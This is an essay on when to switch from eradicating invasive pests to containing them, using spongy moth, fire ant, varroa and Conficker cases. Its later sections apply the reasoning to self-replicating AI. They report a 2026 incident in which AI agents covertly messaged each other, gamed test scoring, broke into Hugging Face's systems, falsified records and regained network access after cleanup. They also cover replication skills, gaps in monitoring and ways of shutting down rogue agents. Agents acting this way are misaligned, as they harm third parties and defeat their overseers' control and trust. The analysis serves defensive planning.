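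With the spongy moth figures of *D* = $380 and *E* = $31,000, the limit is about 37 years at a 4% discount rate and 7 years at 10%. If clearing costs twice as much, the limits fall to about 20 and 4 years. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume open land of equal value in every direction, spread at a constant speed from the first day, and crews who clear the whole patch at once. Real colonies often start slowly, which would lengthen the limits.

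Clearing may also cost less per square kilometre in large patches. Tobin and colleagues' data imply that a tenfold larger area costs only 2.6 times as much to clear, or about $38,000 per square kilometre for a patch of 100 square kilometres and $10,000 per square kilometre for one of 1,000. At $10,000, the limit at a 4% discount rate almost disappears, because the damage on the infested land alone is worth $9,500. However, the areas in the data are often the whole area under regulation, and crews may have treated only part of it.

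The time limits are much shorter if the spread can be slowed. *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones* gives the largest spongy moth colony worth eradicating, which depends on the discount rate. A colony spreading at 21 kilometres a year would reach that size after about nine years at a 4% rate and two years at 10%. Surveyors typically find the ash borer after three to five years, and a delay that long would be acceptable at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

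#### Whether crews can keep up

Spread rate matters again once clearing takes time. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, state that eradicating weeds requires removing them faster than they increase, whether they are dense or sparse. A circular patch of radius *x* gains about 2π*xv* square kilometres a year, so it shrinks only if crews clear more than that.

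Since the radius at discovery is *vT*, crews must clear land at a rate of 2π*v*²*T*. With the same number of crews, doubling the speed of spread therefore cuts the acceptable lag to a quarter. The next table assumes that crews can clear 1,800 square kilometres a year, about the area Slow the Spread treats in an average year.

| Spread rate, km a year | Land gained per year at a radius of 10 km | Longest lag before crews can't keep up |
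|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 km² | 32 years |
| 5 | 310 km² | 11 years |
| 10 | 630 km² | 2.9 years |
| 21 | 1,320 km² | 8 months |

The table is also an illustration, and it assumes that the patch stays round, crews start at full strength on the day of discovery, and one treatment clears the land for good. The second column gives the growth rate when the radius is 10 kilometres. Left alone for a full year, the fastest patch would gain more than that, about 2,700 square kilometres, because its edge lengthens as it spreads.

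With this many crews, a pest that spreads faster than about 3 kilometres a year becomes too large for them before it reaches the 37-year limit. At a 10% discount rate, the same happens above about 6 kilometres a year. A government could pay for more crews, but it can't always add them quickly. For example, the managers of the screwworm barrier in Panama needed 19 months to raise production of sterile flies.

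The problem is harder when land has to be treated more than once. Australia's fire ant program planned six rounds of bait on each piece of land. A circle the size of its 2020–21 operational area would have a radius of about 49 kilometres. If that radius grew by 4.9 kilometres a year, the circle would gain about 1,500 square kilometres annually. To stop the range from growing, crews would have to bait that much land six times, or about 9,000 square kilometres a year, which is more than the entire operational area. The true figure is probably lower because part of the edge is coast and some of the operational area has no ants.

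Clearing also slows near the end, when crews spend most of their time looking for the last few insects. Under international standards, officials can usually declare success after searching adequately and finding none for two or three generations. Some pests reappear after that. The Mediterranean fruit fly has repeatedly turned up in California, and entomologists disagree about whether it survived in numbers too low for traps to detect or arrived again from elsewhere.

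## Deciding to switch under uncertainty

A planner with the right cost model can still give up on eradication too early or too late, because some of the model's inputs are guesses. The pest may occupy more land than surveys suggest, or crews may be unable to kill it in the places where it hides. A planner who is too optimistic spends years on an eradication that can't succeed, while one who is too pessimistic lets a pest become permanent when crews could have removed it.

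### What a trial is worth

Suppose eradication would cost $100 million and save $300 million, but has only a 30% chance of being feasible. If it isn't feasible, the government loses the whole $100 million. Containment is worth $40 million after its costs. The government could also spend $10 million on a one-season trial to find out whether eradication is feasible before choosing.

| Plan | Result if eradication is feasible (30%) | Result if it isn't (70%) | Average |
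|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate at once | $200 million | −$100 million | −$10 million |
| Contain | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Run the trial, then choose | $190 million | $30 million | $78 million |

Without a trial, the government should contain the pest. A trial lets it attempt eradication only when eradication will work, which nearly doubles the average result. The value of information is the most a planner should pay to learn whether eradication will work before choosing. Here it is $48 million, almost five times the price of the trial.

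A trial is worth paying for only if it has a reasonable chance of changing the decision. At these costs, a government that has not run a trial should contain the pest if the chance that eradication is feasible is below about 47%, and eradicate it if the chance is higher. If that chance is below about 6% or above about 93%, a trial is not worth its cost.

The trial also has to be reliable. If it is right only 80% of the time, its average result falls from $78 million to $49 million, and below about 74% the government would do better to contain the pest immediately. A trial on easy ground, or one that ends too soon, could well be that unreliable.

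The pest population may also grow during the trial. The trial is no longer worthwhile if a season's growth cuts the chance that eradication is feasible from 30% to less than 6%, or if the delay costs more than $38 million whichever option the government then chooses. Containing the pest during the trial reduces this risk but adds to the cost.

### Learning how large an invasion is

*Contain or eradicate?* (Moore, Runge and colleagues, 2011) calculates the value of information for a real invasion. *Acacia paradoxa*, a thorny Australian shrub, has a single South African population, on Table Mountain above Cape Town. Surveys put its extent at 310 hectares. In the model, managers can try to eradicate the shrub, contain it by searching a strip around its edge, or do nothing. An eradication attempt has a 10% chance of failure if the extent is 310 hectares and a 50% chance if it is 750.

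If managers know the infested area exactly, eradication is the best choice up to 777 hectares. For the Table Mountain shrub, at 310 hectares, eradication then has an expected cost of 8 million rand over 20 years, compared with 12 million for containment and 146 million for doing nothing. If managers know the area only poorly, eradication is the best choice only when they estimate it at 296 hectares or less. The shrub's expected costs then rise to 33.6 million rand for eradication and 32.8 million for containment.

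The switching point falls so far because surveys are more likely to miss plants than to record plants that aren't there. Moore and colleagues assumed that the true area could be anything from half the estimate to five times the estimate, with the estimate as the most likely value. If the estimate is 310 hectares, the average under this assumption is 672 hectares, and there is about a 35% chance that the shrub covers more than 777. A planner who treats the estimate as exact ignores that chance and is too optimistic about eradication.

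Even so, learning the exact area would save at most 2.6 million rand, or 8% of the expected cost. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that a perfect survey would change the plan from containment to eradication, but the change would save only about 4 million rand on average. The percentage saving is greatest when the estimated area is close to the point where the better choice switches from eradication to containment, as it is here. If the estimate were much smaller, managers would attempt eradication whatever the survey found.

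Moore and colleagues point out that they ignored any growth of the invasion during the survey, so even 8% is probably too high. The error should be small for a shrub that has taken about 120 years to cover a patch 2 kilometres across, but it could be large for fire ants.

The 8% also covers only uncertainty about area. The switching point depends most on how well eradication works, and Moore and colleagues had so little evidence on this that they relied partly on expert opinion. They think learning about effectiveness could be worth at least as much as learning about area. They contrast their result with a 2011 study by Peter Baxter and Hugh Possingham, which found that learning was important for eradicating fire ants in Australia.

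In the acacia model, spread rate has no effect on the switch from eradication to containment, because the chance of success depends only on the area occupied at the start. This assumption is reasonable for a slow-spreading shrub, but not for a pest that can spread faster than crews can remove it.

### When to stop looking

It is also hard to know when an eradication has succeeded. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan, McCarthy and colleagues argue that managers can never be completely sure a weed is gone, because searchers miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. Many programs declare success at an arbitrary level of confidence, such as 95%. Regan and colleagues instead weigh the cost of another survey against the damage the weed would do if managers declared success too early and it escaped.

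Suppose a survey costs $10,000, a wrong declaration costs $1 million, and there is an even chance at the start that the weed is gone. Another survey is worthwhile as long as

(chance that the weed survives) × (chance that a survey finds it) × $1 million > $10,000.

Each survey that finds nothing lowers the first of these chances, until the next survey isn't worth its cost.

| Chance that a survey finds a surviving weed | Empty surveys needed before stopping | Chance that the weed still survives |
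|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5% |
| 30% | 10 | 2.7% |

The weed that is hardest to find needs the most surveys, and managers should still accept a higher risk of being wrong about it.

Regan and colleagues applied their method to bitterweed and concluded that managers should declare it eradicated after three years of surveys that find no plants. Rout and McCarthy used the same data in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (2008) and got 11 years. They also weighed costs against benefits, but they estimated the chance that the weed survived from the record of past sightings and got much higher values. Managers who agree on the economics can therefore differ by eight years on when to stop, depending on how they estimate that chance.

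A large program that clears ten zones and declares each one free of the pest with 95% confidence has a 40% chance of being wrong about at least one. It has to keep some surveillance going in the cleared zones, because a single mistake could undo the rest of the work.

### How long to keep slowing a spread

In *Optimal Control of Spreading Biological Invasions*, Carrasco, MacLeod and colleagues (2009) asked when a government should stop slowing a pest's spread and accept its presence. They modelled an invasion of the United Kingdom by the Colorado potato beetle, which had already settled in much of Europe. In the model, the beetle spreads at 3.1 kilometres a year, and an agency can reduce that speed up to a limit.

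Eradication is best when the invasion is small and the agency can push it back fast enough. If the beetle has spread over a radius of 30 kilometres when someone discovers it, the agency must be able to reduce the rate of spread by at least 5 kilometres a year. That would push the front back by 1.9 kilometres a year, so the campaign would take about 16 years. For a radius of 75 kilometres, the agency needs a reduction of at least 7 kilometres a year, and the campaign would take about 19 years. An agency that can't push the beetle back should slow its spread for a time, then end the campaign.

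Total spending on control is highest when the agency's capacity is just too low to keep up with the pest's spread. A strong agency eradicates the pest and a weak one gives up early, but an agency that can almost stop the pest has good reason to keep paying for years.

In this model the best policy is always full effort or none. That result depends on the assumption that each extra kilometre of slowing costs the same. In Sharov and Liebhold's work, costs rise steeply, which favours slowing the spongy moth without stopping it. Steeply rising costs fit the experience of Slow the Spread better.

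The switch to acceptance also results partly from the model's time limit. Carrasco and colleagues count no damage after a final year, so slowing the beetle just before then brings almost no benefit. They also assume that the agency knows the size of the invasion and how well its methods work, both of which a real agency would have to estimate.

### Giving up too early or too late

A government that is trying to eradicate a pest can usually switch to containment next year, but it may not be able to switch back, because the pest's range may have grown too large. An unmanaged spongy moth colony with a radius of 150 kilometres would pass Sharov and Liebhold's 195-kilometre limit for eradication (at a 4% discount rate) in about two years. If a program slowed the colony's spread to 3.43 kilometres a year, the government would have 13 years to switch back to eradication.

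This asymmetry is a good reason to favour eradication when the two options seem to cost about the same, as they did for the acacia. It is a weaker reason to start an expensive campaign that is unlikely to succeed, because the government can't recover that money either. Combining a trial with containment often limits the spending at risk and preserves the chance to eradicate later.

Money already spent, by contrast, encourages managers to continue for too long. If a $100 million campaign has failed and its managers ask for another $100 million, the decision should take into account the failure, which is evidence that eradication may not be feasible, but not the money spent. Suppose there was a 30% chance at the start that eradication was feasible, and a feasible campaign had a 50% chance of succeeding by now. The failure lowers the chance that eradication is feasible to about 18%, so the second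 $100 million is a worse investment than the first.

Agencies also have reasons to avoid admitting failure. Their staff and budgets may depend on the campaign, and they usually know more about its progress than the politicians who fund it. The US Department of Agriculture may have been avoiding such an admission when it blamed environmental restrictions for the end of its fire ant campaign, though this doesn't prove its motive.

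Persistence is often hard to distinguish from an inability to stop. The Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee's *Red imported fire ants in Australia* (2024) puts federal spending on the ants at A$690 million since 2001. The committee's chair wrote that Australia had "not been close" to eradicating them, although the reconstruction shows a near success in 2004. The committee nevertheless recommended uninterrupted funding until eradication. An unconditional promise of funding would prevent another cut like the one in 2003, but it would also make the program harder to stop if eradication proved impossible.

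### When the pest crosses a border

A government that stops controlling a pest may let it spread to its neighbours. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen's advice to concentrate on the directions in which spread would do the most damage is easy to follow only if one planner counts the damage everywhere. Suppose containing a pest costs one state $60 million and saves $40 million there and $50 million in the state next door. Together the two states gain $30 million, but the first state loses $20 million if it pays alone, so it has reason to stop. Both gain if the neighbour contributes between $20 million and $50 million.

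Agreement is harder if ten neighbours each save $5 million, because each would rather let the others pay. Sometimes those who bear the cost have no part in the decision. Australia, for example, had no say in the US decision to live with fire ants.

Within Australia, a contract called the Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed deals with part of the problem. Plant Health Australia administers it for governments and crop industries. Governments pay between 20% and 100% of an eradication campaign's shared costs, depending on the type of pest, and the affected industries pay the rest. The state where the pest appears therefore doesn't have to pay alone for a campaign that mainly protects others. A government must report a suspected pest within 24 hours of learning about it, or it may lose its right to reimbursement.

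However, cost-sharing under the Deed doesn't cover long-term containment. If eradication fails, the infested state may again have to pay for work that mostly benefits its neighbours.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A failing campaign is easier to stop if everyone has agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose the government in the earlier example starts a campaign because the chance that eradication is feasible is 60%. Its advisers expect a feasible campaign to meet its first-year target 80% of the time, and an infeasible one 30% of the time. If the campaign misses the target, the chance that eradication is feasible falls to 30%. That is well below the 47% at which eradication becomes better than containment, so the government should switch to containment unless the remaining cost has dropped a lot. If the campaign meets the target, the chance rises to 80% and the government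 should continue.

A useful trigger has to separate campaigns that are working from those that aren't. Hectares treated is a poor trigger because a hopeless campaign can treat as much land as a successful one. The number of new colonies found outside the known range is better, if crews search equally hard each year. *A tool to support the decision to switch between eradication and containment* (Cacho and Hester, 2013) describes a spreadsheet that helps managers choose between eradicating, containing and doing nothing over time.

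Under Australia's Deed, a National Management Group of government and industry representatives approves each eradication plan, on the advice of a technical committee. The plan must set a spending level, no higher than 90% of the agreed limit, at which the group has to meet and decide whether to raise the limit, change the plan or turn it into a long-term control program. This forces a decision before the money runs out, but spending alone is weak evidence of whether eradication is working.

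The Department of Agriculture's *National Transition Program Policy Framework* suggests better triggers for the programs that follow a failed eradication. They include missed milestones, a pest found outside the containment area, and a change in the economic case. Planners should also state in advance what they would do in each event. Another possible trigger would allow a return to eradication if it becomes feasible and someone funds it. The framework also has a separate type of program that contains a pest for up to a year to keep that option open.

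Plant Health Australia's *Transition to Management* (2022) sets three conditions for moving from eradication to management under the Deed:

- The pest is already the target of an agreed eradication plan.
- Eradication is no longer technically feasible or no longer worth its cost.
- Existing measures can't manage the pest, and a short transition program can fill the gap.

The transition normally lasts no more than 12 months and can pay for research, training, new pesticide approvals or resistant crop varieties. Before 2016, the Deed's arrangements ended once the group decided a pest could not be eradicated. That gave everyone who depended on the shared money a reason to keep calling a campaign an eradication. A funded transition weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the shared funding still ends a year or so later.

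### Varroa mite in 2023

Australia applied these rules to the varroa mite (*Varroa destructor*), a parasite of honey bees. New South Wales began an eradication campaign in June 2022. The National Management Group was still refining the campaign on September 8, 2023, when it agreed to base the size of new eradication zones on risk (Department of Agriculture, *National Management Group Communiqué*, 2023). Eleven days later, the group decided that eradication was no longer technically feasible (Department of Agriculture, *Varroa destructor*, 2023). The beekeepers' council AHBIC (2023) reported that the decision was unanimous and came 455 days into the campaign.

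The NSW Government's *National industries and governments decide to transition varroa mite program* gives three main reasons for the switch away from eradication. Some people in the bee industry had moved hives illegally or failed to do mandatory tests. A surge in detections showed that the mite was more widespread, and had been present longer, than previously thought. The control area had grown to more than 16,000 square kilometres, which stretched the eradication team to its technical limit.

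The second reason is the error of treating an early estimate of an invasion's size as reliable, which Moore and colleagues warn about. The campaign cost A$101 million, or about A$220,000 a day, so six months of unnecessary eradication would have cost roughly A$40 million. But the campaign also delayed the mite's spread, by more than a year according to the head of the state department that ran it, although he had an interest in finding some success in it. Beekeepers could use that time to prepare, and the state moved straight to an interim plan to slow the mite.

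The varroa case is good evidence that governments and industries can agree to stop an eradication attempt once the facts are clear. It is weaker evidence for fixed triggers, because the official announcements include reasons for the decision but no threshold the mite had crossed. In April 2024 the Senate committee recommended that governments study the varroa response and adjust the fire ant plan accordingly. The fire ant plan was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check what result, if any, would lead governments to stop.

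## What is known about self-replicating software and AI

Pest managers have more than a century of records on how the spongy moth spreads, but planners have no such record for replicating AI and must rely on related evidence. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how hard it is to remove a replicator from the internet. Laboratory tests measure some of the skills an AI would need to replicate. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into another company's systems without permission, but they did not multiply.

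### Six years of cleaning up Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009 a third of computers still lacked the patch. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that take orders from an attacker. Every day they used a formula to generate the names of 250 new web domains, which they then tried to contact. Defenders had to block all 250, because the attackers could send new orders by registering just one.

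In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), the group mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March let the attackers update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. With 250 domains a day, defenders who fail to block one in 10,000 miss one about every 40 days. With 50,000 a day, they miss five every day.

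Blocking the domains cut the attackers off from most of the machines, but it didn't remove the worm or stop it from spreading. The number of infected computers kept growing until about the end of 2010, when there were no more vulnerable machines to infect. The Working Group therefore reduced the harm from the worm without eradicating it, much as Americans do with fire ants. The group said its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

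The blocked domains also produced unusually good data. Defenders directed them to their own servers, called a sinkhole, which logged every attempt by an infected machine to make contact. Asghari and colleagues analysed the logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs recorded internet addresses, not individual computers. A German home connection typically got a new address every day, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have exaggerated Germany's infections. The researchers instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but measures the rate of decline better.

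In each country, infections rose to a peak and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. After the peak, the number of infected machines was

*N*(*t*) = *H*e<sup>−*γt*</sup>,

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then and *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, or a fall of 37% a year. In the slowest countries the number fell by about 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than 50%.

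The Working Group estimated in its report that more than five million computers were infected around the peak. A decline of 37% a year would have left about 900,000 by late 2014, close to the nearly one million that Asghari and colleagues report. At the same rate, going from a million infected machines to one would take another 30 years.

That rate could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a replicating AI. Conficker's creators had abandoned it, so nobody was trying to keep it alive, whereas an AI might resist removal. But people had little reason to remove Conficker quickly, because the worm no longer received orders. People would probably put more effort into removing a more dangerous program.

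#### Whether national campaigns helped

Several countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan, set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries had slower growth, lower peaks or faster cleanup. If the centres had no effect on cleanup, a difference at least as large as the one they found would occur by chance 54% of the time.

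The test compared only a handful of such countries, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Still, the test should have detected a campaign that doubled the rate of cleanup. German and Dutch participants said they had sent Conficker data to internet providers, which may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the Working Group's success in reducing the harm gave providers less reason to help remove the worm.

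The providers' decision was probably a mistake, because a computer with Conficker was also vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Comparing the two sets of logs day by day lowers the overlap to 6%, which is still high for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users.

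Ordinary differences between countries mattered more than the campaigns. Among users of vulnerable Windows versions, peak infection was about 5.5 times higher in countries where unlicensed software was common than in those where it was rare, after adjusting for general technological development. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than old versions of Windows did, so much of the apparent cleanup may have come from people buying new computers.

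Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon infected again. Fire ant programs face the same problem when landowners refuse treatment. Finland is the most encouraging case. It has had a notification and cleanup system since 2005 and consistently low infection rates, although it may have had fewer vulnerable machines to begin with.

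### Removing malware by remote command

The US government has since tried a more direct method. From August 2024 to January 3, 2025, the Justice Department and the FBI used nine court warrants to delete PlugX, malware used by Chinese-backed hackers, from about 4,258 US computers and networks. PlugX receives commands from a central server. With help from French authorities, the FBI used that server to send a command that made the malware delete itself. The FBI had first tested the command and found that it did not affect the computers' normal functions.

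The method needs no cooperation from the owners of infected computers, which solves the main problem with the Conficker campaigns. But nobody has published the share of infections it removed. Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The number of machines cleaned is about 9% of that total, but the true success rate could be much higher, because one machine can use many addresses and owners may have cleaned or discarded some machines before the operation began.

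Authorities can delete malware remotely only while it still accepts commands through a channel they can control. In Mozi, a botnet whose machines communicate directly with one another, a significant share of the machines were still active nearly two years after its takedown. A replicating AI might not accept commands from anyone, and officials would then have to find each copy and shut down the computer running it.

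### What an AI needs to replicate

A worm is a small file that runs on ordinary computers. An AI model depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and for the largest models these take up many times the memory of a home computer. To replicate, an AI has to obtain its weights, get access to suitable computers, install itself there and keep running. It probably also needs money to rent any computers it doesn't steal.

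RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the abilities AI models need to self-replicate, in controlled environments. Its tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

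These scores do not measure the chance that an AI would replicate, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete every step without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. But a population needs only one success to get started. An AI with a 20% chance at each step would succeed about once in 600 attempts, yet 1,000 independent attempts would have an 80% chance of producing at least one copy. Real attempts would be less independent, because the same obstacle could stop all of them and each failure might alert the defenders.

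When AISI published the results on December 18, 2025, it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also searched more than 2,700 test records for signs that models were planning to do badly on purpose, which would make the scores too low. It found none, though the models may have hidden such plans.

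The results cover models released by October 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, that length would have roughly quadrupled between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026.

The size of the weights should slow replication somewhat. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take more than two hours to copy, while a worm would take a fraction of a second. Large models also need servers with several specialised chips, so far fewer machines could run them than could run Conficker. Cloud companies could look for suspicious customers, but screening everyone who rents such a server would be difficult, and some copies might run on stolen access.

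Smaller or older models could run on more computers. AISI reports that models whose weights anyone can download are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A downloadable model wouldn't have to steal its weights to replicate. Somebody could also release it again after a successful eradication, so the risk of reintroduction, as with pests, would be high and permanent.

### The Hugging Face incident

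On July 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details.

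The incident did not involve any known self-replication. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that an agent copied a model's weights to another computer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, among other things.

The group's growth can't be used as a spread rate, because OpenAI had started all of the agents itself and they only had to find the message board. More than 50 joined within hours of the board's first message, and about 1,200 had taken part by July 13, a 24-fold increase in five days. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, including those of every agent that METR had identified as a central coordinator of the attack, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. An AI that controlled its own computers would keep running after a test ended.

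#### How the agents worked together

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They looked for ways to cheat the test's scoring software, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents divided up the work. One issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success but would give the others useful information. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time.

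Cooperation between AI copies is a problem for any calculation that assumes constant damage per copy. In the spongy moth model, doubling the infested area doubles the damage, but a thousand cooperating AI copies might do more than a thousand times the damage of one. However, the agents also interfered with one another's work, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination was useful.

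OpenAI ran the agents in the Hugging Face incident without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in later tests, the company's production setup cut the models' tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often a customer's agent would do it.

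#### Why detection took ten weeks

At least one other message board preceded the July one. Agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and OpenAI staff saw several warning signs before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
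| June 27 | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the compromised system offline; the later rebuild erases the messages |
| July 8 | Agents create a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

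The detection lag was about two weeks if measured to when someone first noticed the messages, and almost ten weeks if measured to the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack. Surveys and traps shorten only the first delay. OpenAI had the evidence in late May, but the leaders responsible for security did not know what it meant.

OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not monitoring these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the software afterwards, on an incident the company already understood. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

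Monitoring will also be less reliable if agents alter the evidence. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records it examined. All the falsification it found was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring software, not people. More extensive tampering would have been harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. An AI trying to hide from investigators would probably be harder to detect than these agents.

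#### Clearing the agents out

OpenAI's first cleanup, which rebuilt the affected system after July 5, erased the messages, but agents set up another board within a day of the tests resuming on July 7. Their model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned to look for one. On July 19, agents using a different model found material that the first group had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's network. A cleanup that stops every running agent can therefore still fail, just as a weed can return from seeds in the soil.

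The second cleanup was much more thorough. Early on July 20, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using the main model's family and locked away the weights. On July 29, it found one more version from that family still running, with little traffic.

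OpenAI took nine days to find the last known version, even though it owned the computers, had started the agents and could search its own records. Investigators looking for copies on other people's machines would have none of those advantages. OpenAI has not said how many copies it shut down or how long each took to find, so the nine days cannot be treated as a clearance rate.

The damage to Hugging Face appears to have been limited. The Record reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and safety filters on leading commercial models blocked some of that work, so the team used a downloadable model on its own computers instead. Restricting access to capable AI may therefore also slow down the people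 searching for rogue copies.

Neither company has given a total cost for the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, was still on hold in late August. METR's investigation alone used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $330 per agent on the message board, and it did not cover finding the agents or shutting them down.

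### Shutting down an AI that resists

A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without the permission of the company whose computers it uses. In February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start one. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against active efforts to shut it down, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains a possible motive, which is that companies train models to solve problems by almost any means available, and more computing power can help them do that.

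Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more worried after studying the July attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), she wrote that agents would likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. Such agents might then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch them. Her personal forecast depends on continued rapid progress. It also concerns a population inside a company, which might grow without copying itself to outside computers.

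Once copies are outside, no single organisation can shut them all down. In 2025 the research institute RAND examined three extreme responses to a catastrophic loss of control:

- releasing another AI to hunt down the rogue one
- shutting down parts of the global internet
- using nuclear explosions to create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics

RAND concluded that a hunter AI, an internet shutdown and the destruction of electronics all had a mixed chance of success and a significant risk of collateral damage. Each has a rough counterpart in pest control. The hunter AI resembles biological control, with the added danger that the hunter could itself become a pest. An internet shutdown is a very broad quarantine, and destroying electronics is like felling every ash tree to starve the ash borer. The last two would also harm the hospitals, banks and power companies that the response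 was meant to protect, so they could make sense only if the expected damage from the AI was enormous.

Governments would first need to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. The July incident shows how slow this can be even when companies cooperate. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

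### Quantities nobody has measured

No published study gives the rate at which AI copies multiply outside a laboratory. It can't be calculated from test scores, because growth would depend on how much each copy earns or steals. Suppose a copy earns $600 a day and needs a server that costs $500 a day. It can pay for its own server and a fifth of another, so the population grows by 20% a day and doubles about every four days. If each copy's earnings fall to $500, growth stops. A small change in income, or in how often cloud companies close suspicious accounts, could therefore turn rapid growth into decline.

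The yearly damage per copy is also unknown. The Conficker botnet's operators used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people at $50 to $100 each, which implies losses of roughly $50–100 million. That estimate covers only one fraud using one worm and excludes the cost of repairing computers. A replicating AI could do almost no damage if it only used spare computing power, or a great deal if it attacked hospitals or power grids.

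Nobody knows what it would cost to find and remove a copy either. The PlugX operation has a published count of cleaned machines but no published cost per machine, and its method depended on a central server. The chance that a search would miss a copy matters just as much, because one survivor could rebuild the population. Investigators could estimate it by hiding harmless test copies on volunteers' computers and counting how many a search team found. The result would still be a poor guide to how often searches miss copies that move or alter records to avoid discovery.

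## A switching rule for replicating AI

Planners can't yet calculate when to stop trying to eradicate replicating AI because they lack measurements of growth and removal costs. Two simple tests show which measurements they need. The growth test checks whether defenders can remove copies fast enough for eradication to be possible, and the cost test checks whether eradication is worth the cost. Both tests are illustrations rather than established methods, and their dollar figures are hypothetical.

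### The growth test

Suppose the number of running copies doubles every *T* days when nobody removes any. Each copy then produces an average of 0.693/*T* new copies a day, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If defenders take an average of *L* days to find and remove a copy, it leaves 0.693*L*/*T* successors. The population shrinks only if that number is below one, which means

*L* < *T*/0.693.

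| Doubling time without removal | Longest average time to find and remove a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 4.3 days |
| 1 week | 10 days |
| 30 days | 43 days |
| 1 year | 17 months |

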